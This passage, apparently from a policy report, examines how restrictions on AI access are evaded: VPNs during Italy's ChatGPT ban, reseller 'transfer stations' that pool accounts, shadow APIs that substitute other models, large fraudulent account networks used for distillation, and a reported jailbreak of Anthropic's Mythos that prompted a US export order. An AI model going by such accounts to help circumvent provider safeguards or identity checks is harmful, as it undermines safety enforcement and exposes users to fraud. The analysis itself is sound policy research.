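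These figures show that people were looking for a way around the ban, but not how many reached ChatGPT. Few people use Tor bridges at any time. Output may have stayed stable because Italian programmers evaded the ban, or because they used a tool it didn't cover, such as GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also runs on OpenAI's technology. Some may have managed well without help. Many companies forbid VPNs on work computers, so evasion may have been more common at home. Four working days are too few to show how people would have responded to a ban that lasted a year.

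### More ChatGPT where OpenAI refuses to sell it

OpenAI's refusals have lasted much longer than Italy's ban, so their effects should be easier to find. Bao and colleagues looked for them in about 340,000 scientific preprints, papers that researchers post online before a journal accepts them. The team took abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, had ChatGPT "polish" them, and trained a classifier to distinguish the two versions. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate", which made the polished abstracts easier to recognize.

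In August 2023, the classifier flagged about 22 per cent of preprints from China and 11 per cent of those from countries where OpenAI offered ChatGPT. No major Chinese chatbot was open to the general public until the end of that month. Other American chatbots were generally unavailable in the countries OpenAI excluded, including China, so most Chinese authors whose preprints were flagged had probably used a model whose provider refused to serve them.

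Bao and colleagues then adjusted for subject and month. In biology and medicine, preprints whose authors all lacked legal access were 7.9 percentage points more likely to show signs of ChatGPT use. In a separate collection, mostly physics, mathematics and computer science, the gap was 2.2 points.

Higher use of ChatGPT by scientists in countries OpenAI refuses to serve doesn't show that the refusal increased use. ChatGPT is especially useful to people who have to publish in a second language, and more than 80 per cent of the preprints from excluded countries came from China. Bao and colleagues tried to remove the effect of language by comparing only Asian countries where English isn't an official language. Use was again 2.2 points higher where OpenAI refused service. But Chinese scientists may still have wanted ChatGPT more than their Japanese or South Korean colleagues did, and comparing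 countries can't show how much they would have used it with open access.

The researchers also examined the period from ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022 to February 5, 2023, when it had no major rival. They found no significant difference between countries with and without access. This is weak evidence because ChatGPT was so new that the classifier flagged only slightly more abstracts than it had wrongly flagged before the launch. Even if OpenAI's refusals had prevented half of all use in the excluded countries, the study would probably have missed the effect.

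A classifier trained on abstracts also detects only ChatGPT's use in writing. If scientists in countries with access mostly used it for programming, the study would undercount them. Scientists are also more likely than most people to have the skill to find a workaround and a strong professional reason to do so. The results suggest that a provider would struggle to keep its model from a rival country's researchers, but they provide little evidence of how many ordinary people a refusal deters.

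OpenAI's checks were also fairly weak at the time. A new user needed an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country, and online sellers offered both. In July 2024, after the period covered by the study's data, OpenAI took further steps to block API traffic from unsupported countries.

### Anthropic checks who its customers are

Anthropic, which Qian considers the provider strictest about location, began with similar requirements. Customers needed a foreign phone number, a foreign credit card and a matching billing address. A Chinese company could still buy access openly through a subsidiary in another country.

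In September 2025, Anthropic extended its regional restrictions to foreign subsidiaries. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any company that is more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever the subsidiary operates. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use its models to improve their own.

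The rule cost Anthropic revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*, which cites the Financial Times. If so, the rule affected a lot of business. Large companies can't easily hide who owns them, because they have contracts, auditors and published accounts. But some of the lost customers may have kept using Anthropic's services through a reseller, so the lost revenue may overstate how much access was lost.

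In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026) reports that a revised privacy policy, which took effect on July 8, covers these checks for the Free, Pro and Max plans but not for business subscriptions. Techzine suggested that Anthropic wanted the checks so it could restore the two models it had disabled under the US order of June 2026.

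Complaints about closed accounts followed in the autumn. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes posts on Reddit, X and Telegram by people who said they had lost access after proving their identity with Russian documents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some users with Chinese passports passed a check and kept using Claude, while another passed on October 31, faced a second check on November 12 and then lost the account. Anthropic had released no totals by November 12, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had closed a few hundred accounts or many thousands.

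Anthropic's new usage policy also took effect on November 12. Russian media and Telegram channels reported that Anthropic would begin excluding employees of Russian companies that day, even those working abroad. According to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), the exclusion was already in place, and the lists of supported countries from May and November are identical. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) likewise describes most of the changes as clarifications.

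The policy excludes anyone physically in an unsupported country. It also excludes companies based in or controlled from one, along with their employees. A passport therefore doesn't reliably show whether someone is excluded. Under the written rules, a Russian citizen living in Berlin and working for a German company may use Claude, but a French citizen in Paris whose employer belongs to a Chinese group may not. The complaints don't prove that Anthropic was excluding people by nationality, because users may not know, or may not mention, what else the company had noticed about their accounts. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic may ask for identification after someone connects from an unsupported region or resells access without permission.

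From November 20, 2026, OpenAI reviews outside platforms that connect users directly to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). These platforms must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. This could help OpenAI trace customers who come through legitimate companies, but unofficial resellers have no reason to apply for approval.

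### Claude at a tenth of the price

Chinese users who can't or don't want to deal with Anthropic directly can use an unofficial reseller, known in China as a "transfer station". The reseller forwards customers' requests to Anthropic through accounts it controls and sends back the answers. Customers pay in yuan through WeChat Pay or Alipay, and they don't need a foreign bank card, an Anthropic account or a VPN.

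Evasion normally costs extra, but these resellers undercut the official price. According to Qian, they usually charge one yuan for usage that Anthropic sells for a dollar, about a seventh of the list price, and some charge a tenth or less. They save money by reselling free trial credit and discounted access, and by splitting flat-rate subscriptions among several customers. Some accounts may also come from people using stolen credit cards, though Qian couldn't establish how many.

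The trade has several layers, and most participants work in only one or two. Wholesalers supply accounts, phone numbers and payment methods. Resellers run the service customers connect to. Their customers include students, professors, programmers, companies, and smaller sellers who repackage the access to sell on the shopping site Taobao. If Anthropic closes one reseller's accounts, the wholesalers and customers remain, and a new reseller can open within hours. The airports that sell ways around the Great Firewall survive police raids for much the same reason.

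Resellers can also spread the cost of stricter checks. If an account costs *K* dollars to obtain, lasts *L* months and serves *n* customers, it costs each customer *K*/(*nL*) dollars a month. For example, a hypothetical $60 account that lasts two months and serves 20 people costs each of them $1.50 a month. If new checks double the price of an account and halve its life, each person's share rises to $6. Someone buying the same account alone would go from paying $30 a month to $120. Identity checks therefore discourage individuals much more than they discourage a reseller's customers. However, an account used by 20 people behaves less like one person's account, which gives the provider a reason to investigate it.

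Qian's account relies on informal conversations, public forums and desk research, and nobody has a reliable count of resellers or their customers. She mentions that Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026, which may partly reflect traffic that originated in China. But Singapore also has many technology companies and banks, so the figure is only weak evidence of this.

The trade is illegal in China because the resellers offer AI services without registering them. The authorities mostly leave small sellers alone, though Qian writes that the risk grows with the size of the business. China could probably do more damage to these resellers than Anthropic can, since they advertise openly and take payment through Chinese apps. But it has little reason to while its own developers benefit from the trade.

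Cheap resold access puts both customers and outsiders at risk. A reseller can read everything that passes through its servers, including a company's source code, and Chinese developers warn of fraud and blackmail based on customers' data. Identity checks have also created demand for other people's documents and faces. Qian points to an earlier black market in accounts for Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's eyes, where merchants sold scans of people in Cambodia and Kenya for less than $30. Strangers may later open bank accounts in the names of people whose faces or documents are sold in such markets.

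Resellers also weaken one of the main safety advantages of hosted models, the provider's power to ban dangerous users. The provider sees only the reseller's pooled account, so a ban may cut off 20 programmers for a while and leave the dangerous user free to use the reseller's next account. The provider can still make the model refuse dangerous requests from anyone, but it can't reliably identify the people who send them or keep them out.

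### What the customers get

A customer who pays a reseller for a leading model may not receive it. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this on services they call "shadow APIs". They excluded legitimate intermediaries such as Microsoft's Azure cloud, which document where they send requests.

The researchers first looked for resellers in the published code of scientific papers. They began with papers accepted at two major AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects that used language models through an API. Twenty-one of these used at least one unofficial reseller. Searching GitHub for the resellers' addresses led to more papers and resellers, for a total of 17 services used in 187 papers. Peer-reviewed conferences and journals had accepted 116 of the papers. Most of the authors worked at institutions in places such as China, where some providers refuse service.

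Zhang and colleagues then tested three of the 17 resellers in depth, choosing popular ones that offered many models. Each sold eight models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, making 24 combinations of reseller and model. The researchers sent each one carefully chosen questions and compared the style of its answers with that of known models, a technique called fingerprinting. Eleven of the 24 failed the test, and another three gave answers noticeably unlike the official model's.

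Models could perform much worse through resellers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 per cent of questions correctly on MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams, when the researchers used Google's own service. Supposedly the same model scored about 37 per cent through the three resellers.

A failed fingerprint test is strong evidence that something is wrong, but it can't prove what a reseller is running or that the reseller means to deceive. The 45.83 per cent figure covers only these three resellers during the weeks of the test. Qian writes that the researchers audited all 17, which overstates their work. They did check who ran all 17, and found that 15 belonged to individuals with no verifiable identity and only one had a valid corporate registration. Four had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing.

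Poor quality is itself a form of friction, because the customer doesn't know which answers are correct. This is true even when the reseller is cheaper per correct answer. On these figures, if an official answer cost a dollar and the reseller charged a tenth of that, each correct answer would cost about $1.19 from Google and 27 cents from the reseller. A programmer may notice a wrong answer when the code fails to run, but a student who asks a medical question may not notice anything. A scientist who unknowingly tests a different model from the one named in the paper may publish results that nobody can reproduce.

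This fraud partly helps to enforce the provider's restrictions, because a customer whose requests for Claude are secretly passed to a cheaper Chinese model never reaches Claude. Counting the customers of resellers would therefore overstate how many people in China use American models. Some disappointed customers may decide to pay for a Chinese model sold under its own name, especially if it is nearly as good. A well-funded laboratory is less likely to put up with being cheated, because it can test what it receives and change suppliers, or set up its own accounts.

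### How access becomes copying

A laboratory that does reach the real model can use it for distillation. It saves the answers that the stronger model, called the teacher, gives to a large number of questions. It then adjusts the weights of its own model, the student, to minimise

−Σ log *p*(next token in the teacher's answer | the question and the answer so far),

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to each token the teacher actually wrote. The sum is smallest when the student considers the teacher's answers very likely.

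A single account that asked millions of questions would stand out, so a laboratory has an incentive to spread them over many accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic reported "distillation attacks" by Chinese laboratories and said that one proxy network had managed "more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts" (quoted in Qian). If each account asked 50 questions a day, which is plausible for a busy human user, 20,000 accounts could collect a million answers a day. On April 23 the White House warned in a memo that Chinese organisations were running "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns through "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

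Qian argues that most customers for the proxy accounts want a good model at a low price, and that a few leading laboratories make up only a small part of a much larger trade. She thinks both documents misdescribe the market by presenting the accounts as tools that those laboratories built to extract American models.

This larger trade may lead to distillation anyway. Every question and answer passes through the reseller's servers, where the reseller can keep a copy. Records of programming work are especially valuable because they include long chains of reasoning and show which solutions the customer accepted. Several Chinese developers told Qian or wrote publicly that resellers make their real profit by selling these records and offer cheap access only to attract customers. She couldn't confirm that resellers do this systematically or find out who buys the records, but she found several collections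 of answers from Claude Opus 4.6 on Hugging Face with no clear explanation of their origin.

If the resellers do sell their records, detecting distillation becomes much harder. Anthropic can look for accounts that send suspiciously similar questions in bulk, but a programmer who asks for help with a broken website sends nothing suspicious. The answer may still end up in a training set months later without the programmer knowing. To prevent that, Anthropic would have to stop the reselling.

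People disagree about how much all this explains the progress of Chinese models, and the evidence so far can't settle the question. The number of fraudulent accounts shows how hard someone tried to collect answers, but not how much the answers improved the resulting model. To measure that, the laboratory that built the model would have to train it again without the copied answers and compare the two versions, and it has little reason to publish the result. Anthropic has an interest in the question too. In its September 2025 statement, it warned about distillation and called for strong export controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors.

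Distillation probably can't explain everything a student model can do. The model first needs general training on a huge amount of text, which takes chips and skilled engineers no matter how many answers the laboratory has copied. Copied answers are most useful later, when developers teach the model to reason through a problem or work on software. They could save a laboratory months of work at that stage without accounting for most of the model's abilities.

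Distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers, removes part of the advantage of keeping a model hosted. A provider can close a laboratory's account, but the laboratory keeps the answers it has already saved. If it trains its own model on them and publishes the weights, anyone can download some of the hosted model's abilities, including people the provider has banned. Identity checks and account closures can still slow the collection of answers, and a laboratory that gets a hundred thousand answers before its accounts close has much less to train on than one that gets a hundred million.

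## Which legal powers reach model weights and hosted models, and what happened when they were used?

OpenAI and Anthropic chose most of their restrictions on hosted models themselves, but a government can also order a provider to refuse customers or a developer to withhold a model's weights. In the United States, the main legal tool for this is export control, which covers software and technical knowledge as well as goods. In the 1990s, officials used export controls to try to keep strong encryption software, which was easy to copy, from spreading abroad.

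### The fight over encryption

For much of the 1990s, American law classed strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a licence from the State Department. Officials readily approved only weak versions, usually with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found one such key in about eight days by using roughly 120 computers to try possible values. The US edition of Netscape's browser used 128-bit keys, which have 2^88 times as many possible values, but most foreign users got the 40-bit edition.

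In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that encrypted email far more strongly than the export rules allowed. Other people posted it online, and it soon spread abroad. The customs service investigated Zimmermann for about three years, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, and the government didn't stop people from exporting books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a newer version and rebuilt the program from them.

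Officials made the same odd distinction in 1994, when they told Philip Karn, an engineer, that he could export a cryptography textbook but not a disk holding the code printed in it. Nobody could use this loophole for a large AI model. The weights of Kimi K3, for example, would fill about 520 million pages at one byte per character and 3,000 characters a page.

Two academics challenged the controls in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 because he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal appeals panel ruled for him two to one in 1999. The judges held that programmers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing rules were an unlawful *prior restraint*, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and a rejected applicant couldn't get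 a prompt hearing in court. The full appeals court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In April 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers source code. It added that the government has more room to regulate code than a political pamphlet, because code also makes a computer do something. The court sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new rules. Neither of the two cases ended with a binding judgment against the controls, though people often cite them as proof that "code is speech".

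The government had largely given up controlling encryption exports by then. From January 2000, companies could export most retail encryption products after a single technical review, whatever the key length, and people could post source code online if they notified the government. Besides the lawsuits, the government faced pressure because online shops needed strong encryption and American companies were losing sales to foreign products that the controls didn't cover. Researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 such products from 35 countries.

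The export controls weakened encryption for millions of ordinary users abroad, who kept whatever browser they had, but did little against anyone who cared enough to look for PGP. They also unintentionally left a security flaw. In 2015, researchers found that many web servers still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

### The exemption for published files

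The Commerce Department now runs most export controls on commercial technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Cremean (2026) describes this law as central to American efforts to stop rivals from using American AI for military and economic gain. The detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations, don't apply to software or technology that its owner has *published*, meaning, roughly, that anyone can get it and pass it on freely. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces this exemption to the free-speech values of the First Amendment.

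Under the exemption, a developer may need a licence to send secret weights to one company in Dubai but not to post the same weights publicly. There is some logic to this, because a licence condition can bind a named buyer but can't be enforced on a file that anyone can download.

The Biden administration kept the exemption when it first tried to control weights directly. Its AI Diffusion Rule, of January 2025, would have required a licence to export the closed weights of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers estimate the number with the formula

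*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. A model that used 400 billion parameters per token and trained on 40 trillion tokens would need 9.6 × 10^25 calculations, just below the limit.

*The Open Weight Paradox* objects that the rule left most open development outside the controls. The rule also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, since there is no point in guarding a model when people can download a better one for free. Each stronger open-weight release, from any country, would therefore have shrunk the set of models the rule covered.

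The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, and said it had "stifled American innovation". That left no export rule specifically for weights when the administration decided a year later that it needed one.

### The order of June 12, 2026

In early June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Mythos 5 was for companies that Anthropic had vetted, and Fable 5, which had extra safeguards, was for everyone else. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, Anthropic would need a licence to provide either model anywhere outside the United States, or to any foreign person inside it, and would face penalties if it didn't comply.

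An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards. Masnick (2026) identifies the company as Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. The administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks.

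Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. The department can act quickly this way because it doesn't have to publish a draft rule or wait for comments. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so that night it switched off both models for every customer worldwide.

The block widened at each step. The regulation Lutnick cited covers military-intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. His letter extended the restriction to all foreign nationals. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) notes that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic then extended the restriction to Americans.

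This was overblocking on the scale of Russia's campaign against Telegram, but here the company did most of it. Anthropic risked penalties for serving one foreigner by mistake, while the order didn't penalise it for turning away Americans, though it lost their business. Any provider in that position will block too much. A government could reduce the overblocking by giving the provider time to build an identity check, or by accepting a reasonable effort instead of perfect compliance, but either would let some foreigners keep their access for a while.

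Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had agreed to further safeguards. Cody takes this as a sign that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. That may be right, but the official had said from the start that the lockdown would last a few weeks, so its end after 18 days could also mean that the plan worked. If the aim was to deny everyone the models for a short time, the order was far more thorough than any firewall, because the weights had never left Anthropic's control and resellers can't sell access when the provider's service is off.

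The shutdown gave customers a good reason to want models that nobody could switch off, since a company running an open-weight model on its own machines would not have lost access. By late October, open-weight models were "surging in popularity" in the United States, according to *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026). It's hard to say how much of this the June order caused, since many of these models are also cheap and good.

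### Was anyone exporting anything?

The order rested on the idea that Anthropic exports a model when a foreigner uses it. The Harvard Law Review essay casts doubt on this. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a *deemed export*. If a laboratory in California gives a German engineer a copy of its weights, it has probably exported them to Germany.

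A customer of Fable sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights, the design or the code. The Commerce Department has said that "potential access" to technology is not a release, and it has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. A customer in Berlin is in much the same position, because the model stays on its server and only the answer crosses the border.

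Commerce could reply that access makes distillation possible. The essay answers by comparing distillation to reverse engineering. The deemed-export rule covers source code but exempts object code, the version that a computer runs, even though an engineer can recover some of the source from it. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise shouldn't make a chatbot's answers controlled. The comparison is good but not decisive, because distillation on an industrial scale may reveal much more than reverse engineering usually does, and no court has compared them.

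The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that a single answer might itself be controlled technology if someone needs it to build a controlled item, as with instructions for making a restricted missile part. This avoids the question of what counts as a release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But it would justify requiring a licence only for certain answers, whereas Lutnick demanded one for the whole model.

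The essay also considers whether Anthropic could rely on the exemption for published software, and calls this a "plausible out". That seems generous, because anyone could subscribe to Fable, but Anthropic never published the model itself.

Legion Legaltech sued over the order in a federal court in Washington on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never have to rule on them. The legal weakness may not matter much to a government that wants to act quickly, because a large company with staff, offices and contracts in the country will usually comply first and argue afterwards. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding but obeyed it the same night.

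### Eleven days in July

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27. In between, the American government could threaten Moonshot but couldn't give it orders.

On July 23 a White House official accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 with banned Nvidia chips and with answers distilled from American models, according to *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Lawfare reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table" and that there was talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Moonshot published the weights four days after the accusation. That day, Govrin wrote in *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* that Kimi K3 had narrowly beaten Fable 5 on a public ranking of web-programming ability. The ranking is weak evidence of hacking skill,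 but it shows that a rival to Fable was free to download soon after the June order.

Officials could also have used the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled American goods or technology without a licence. A government panel had already approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, 2026). Listing Moonshot would have made it harder for the company to buy American chips, but it would not have stopped Americans from downloading Kimi K3, because the list restricts only what is sent to a firm.

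Powers over imports fit the case better. In 2024 the Commerce Department used one of them to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Kaspersky's customers had to keep dealing with the company to get regular updates, whereas someone who has the Kimi K3 weights needs nothing more from Moonshot.

| Power | What it can reach | Main limit for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Closed weights sent abroad or given to a foreign employee | Exempts published weights; doubtful basis for hosted access |
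| Entity List | Controlled American goods and technology sent to a named firm | Americans can still use the firm's models |
| Financial sanctions | Payments to a named firm and other dealings with it, including some cloud services | Exempts "informational materials"; a free download needs no payment |
| Import powers over communications technology | Software and services from foreign adversaries | Can't recall copies that people already hold |

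The exemption for informational materials comes from a 1988 amendment to protect trade in materials such as books and films. Nobody knows whether it covers model weights. If it does, the Treasury could still sanction Moonshot as a company and punish Americans who paid for its hosted service, but it would have trouble punishing Americans for possessing the weights.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. In the letter, which Microsoft (2026) published, they compare open weights to open-source software, which generations of American engineers have built on, and argue that customers want models they can adapt without depending on one supplier. The signatories have a financial interest in this, since Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on and Microsoft rents out servers. But they concede the main objection,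 that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" (quoted from Nvidia's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*).

The administration had not banned Chinese weights by late autumn, but it did create a review system for American models under a framework it hadn't published. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the system "de facto" licensing and says it was unclear which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, and whether a developer could share a model with a foreign government. The judges in Bernstein's case objected to licensing without clear standards, and a similar objection applies here because developers can hardly meet standards they aren't allowed to see.

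### Beijing writes its own rules

Chinese officials have begun to consider whether the country shares too much of its AI, whereas governments usually worry about models coming in or leaking out to enemies. In July they talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to a Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

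The draft rules of October 16 were milder than those talks suggested. They would add 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them in AI. The rules would ban exports of some of these, such as systems that write and mutate malicious code by themselves, or the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. Others would need an export licence, including AI tools that help find security flaws and models that have at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities. Chan (2026) notes in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters.

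However, the ministry promised automatic licences for open-source releases. Its spokesperson said an exporter could report such a release and go ahead almost at once. The same would apply to companies that install a restricted model in their own computing centres abroad. The draft's exemption for technology that is already public resembles the American one.

Even if officials grant every licence, they learn of each release while they can still prevent it. The draft also lets the ministry make licences harder to get later without creating a new system. Catherine Thorbecke similarly wrote in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing was making clear it could shut off the outflow, though it wasn't doing so.

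One part took effect immediately. China's Ministry of Commerce, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), told exporters to register before selling a listed technology abroad, licensing it for use there or letting a foreign owner take it over. They must name the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. Requirements suited to a sale to one customer make little sense for a free download, where the recipient could be anyone.

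The system can apparently handle that. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on October 22 an account linked to the state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and licensing overseas. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026), from the Washington research group CNAS, describes the draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open models. Open releases have continued so far, and Moonshot was still able to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

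The size limit is easy to design around. If it became an obstacle, a developer could build a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, which, if trained well, might be better than a mediocre one with 3 trillion. America's limit of 10^26 calculations had the same weakness, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing. The draft's second test, world-leading ability, avoids this problem but is harder to measure, and a model that meets it may be ordinary within months.

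### Are weights speech?

To license the release of model weights, the US government would have to decide how to classify them legally. If a court treated weights as fully protected speech, it would apply *strict scrutiny*, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and use the narrowest effective rule. The judges in Junger's case applied an easier test to a rule aimed at what code does rather than what it expresses. Under that test, the government needs a substantial reason and a rule that doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary.

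Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights don't qualify for First Amendment protection the way source code did. Programmers read source code to understand each other's ideas, but weights mainly instruct a machine, and nobody could learn much by reading billions of them. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

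Another essay in Lawfare argues the opposite, that language models are models of expression and so have a strong claim to count as "pure speech" themselves. This view has some merit, since a film on a disk is also a long string of numbers that nobody reads, and the Constitution protects it because of what comes out when someone plays it. But a director chose what is in the film, while a developer doesn't choose, or even know, most of what a model will write. Rozenshtein's argument is therefore more convincing for a general model released as a product. It is weaker when a researcher publishes a small altered model to demonstrate a flaw, because the weights are then part of the evidence for a scientific claim.

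*Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) could also make it harder to restrict access to foreign weights. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The card was free and took a minute to fill in, but the Court found that having to ask the government for such material would deter people from reading it. If the government required a similar step before people could download Kimi K3, it would have to persuade judges that they wanted a tool rather than ideas.

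Vagle argues that the government should build free-speech protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not courts eventually rule that weights are speech. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, suggests what those protections might involve. It required a censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly if it wanted to keep a film off the screen, and prove its case there. An AI licensing office could follow the same rules. It would act less quickly and less secretly than the government did with the June order, but its decisions would be much more likely to survive a lawsuit.

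### Where a law could take hold

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. Events in 2026 support this view. Commerce could stop Anthropic in an evening because a single American company held the only copies of the weights. Commerce had no comparable power over Moonshot before July 27, and nobody had such power after that date.

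In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) examine what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether a government could carry it out, and what it would mean for countries that want control over the technology they rely on. The form of a ban and its feasibility depend on whom the government wants to stop. Orders to American repositories and cloud companies would stop most businesses from using the models, but a ban that also covered private copies would require searches that few courts would allow.

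The third is awkward for Washington. The June order cut off allied governments and companies along with everyone else, which gives foreign ministries reason to prefer weights they can store at home, even Chinese ones. Keeping weights secret does gain the United States some months, so a third essay in Lawfare goes too far when it calls it a fallacy that the country stays ahead by denying its best models to rivals. But each cutoff makes foreign customers less willing to depend on American models, so a government that expects to need this power in an emergency should use it rarely.

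Regulators could apply less drastic rules to models that developers haven't released yet. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* suggests three templates: the certification of new aircraft designs, the staged approval of medicines, and the accident-prevention rules for nuclear plants. The medical one fits AI best. A developer might first offer a model to a small group on its own servers, then sell access to the public, and publish the weights only if neither stage had revealed a serious danger. A regulator could still stop the release during the first two stages. It could also leave ordinary models alone, which is the appeal of the "model-by-model approach" that Just Security has recommended. Just Security warned that controls on all open models would force developers to check every user's identity, and a model that only approved users can download is no longer open.

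A staged system binds only developers within a government's reach. To slow other developers, the US government still relies mainly on chip controls. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a new rule restricting sales of American AI chips to third-party data centres abroad (Johnson, in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

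## Is computing hardware a better place to enforce than the network?

Unlike a banned article, a large model's weights are useless without a machine that can run them. Those machines are harder to multiply than files, because a smuggled chip can't be copied the way a leaked file can. A government that can't stop the file from spreading may therefore still be able to limit who can use it.

### What it takes to run a model

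A computer that runs a language model reads billions of weights for each token it produces, so it has to keep them in fast memory. It also needs working memory for the conversation so far. Meta's Llama 3 70B normally uses about a third of a megabyte per token, or 33 GB for a conversation of 100,000 tokens, and a provider needs separate working memory for each user.

Companies usually run large models on data-centre chips called accelerators. Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB of fast memory and its newer B200 has about 180 GB. The best gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 GB. The table gives the smallest number of chips that can hold each set of weights, not counting working memory.

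| Model | Size of weights | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters at 4 bits | 13.5 GB | One gaming card |
| 122 billion parameters at 4 bits | 61 GB | Two gaming cards |
| 1 trillion parameters at 4 bits | 500 GB | Seven H100s or three B200s |
| Kimi K3 as published | 1.56 TB | 20 H100s or nine B200s |
| 1 trillion parameters at 16 bits | 2 TB | 25 H100s or 12 B200s |

Renting accelerators costs far less than buying them for anyone who needs the model only briefly. Orders listed in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a research group's study of chip smuggling, imply a price of about $25,000 per H100, so seven would cost $175,000. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or $80,000 a chip. If the contract lasts three years,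 that is about $3 an hour per chip. At that rate, four B200s, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits with memory left over to run it, cost about $2,000 a week. Two servers of eight B200s, enough for the 16-bit version, cost about $8,000 a week. A customer without a long contract would probably pay more, but a criminal gang could still afford it.

A smaller model doesn't need a data centre. In June, The AI Bench (2026), a hardware guide, priced a home machine that runs a 122-billion-parameter model at $8,500, about the price of a $200-a-month AI subscription for three and a half years.

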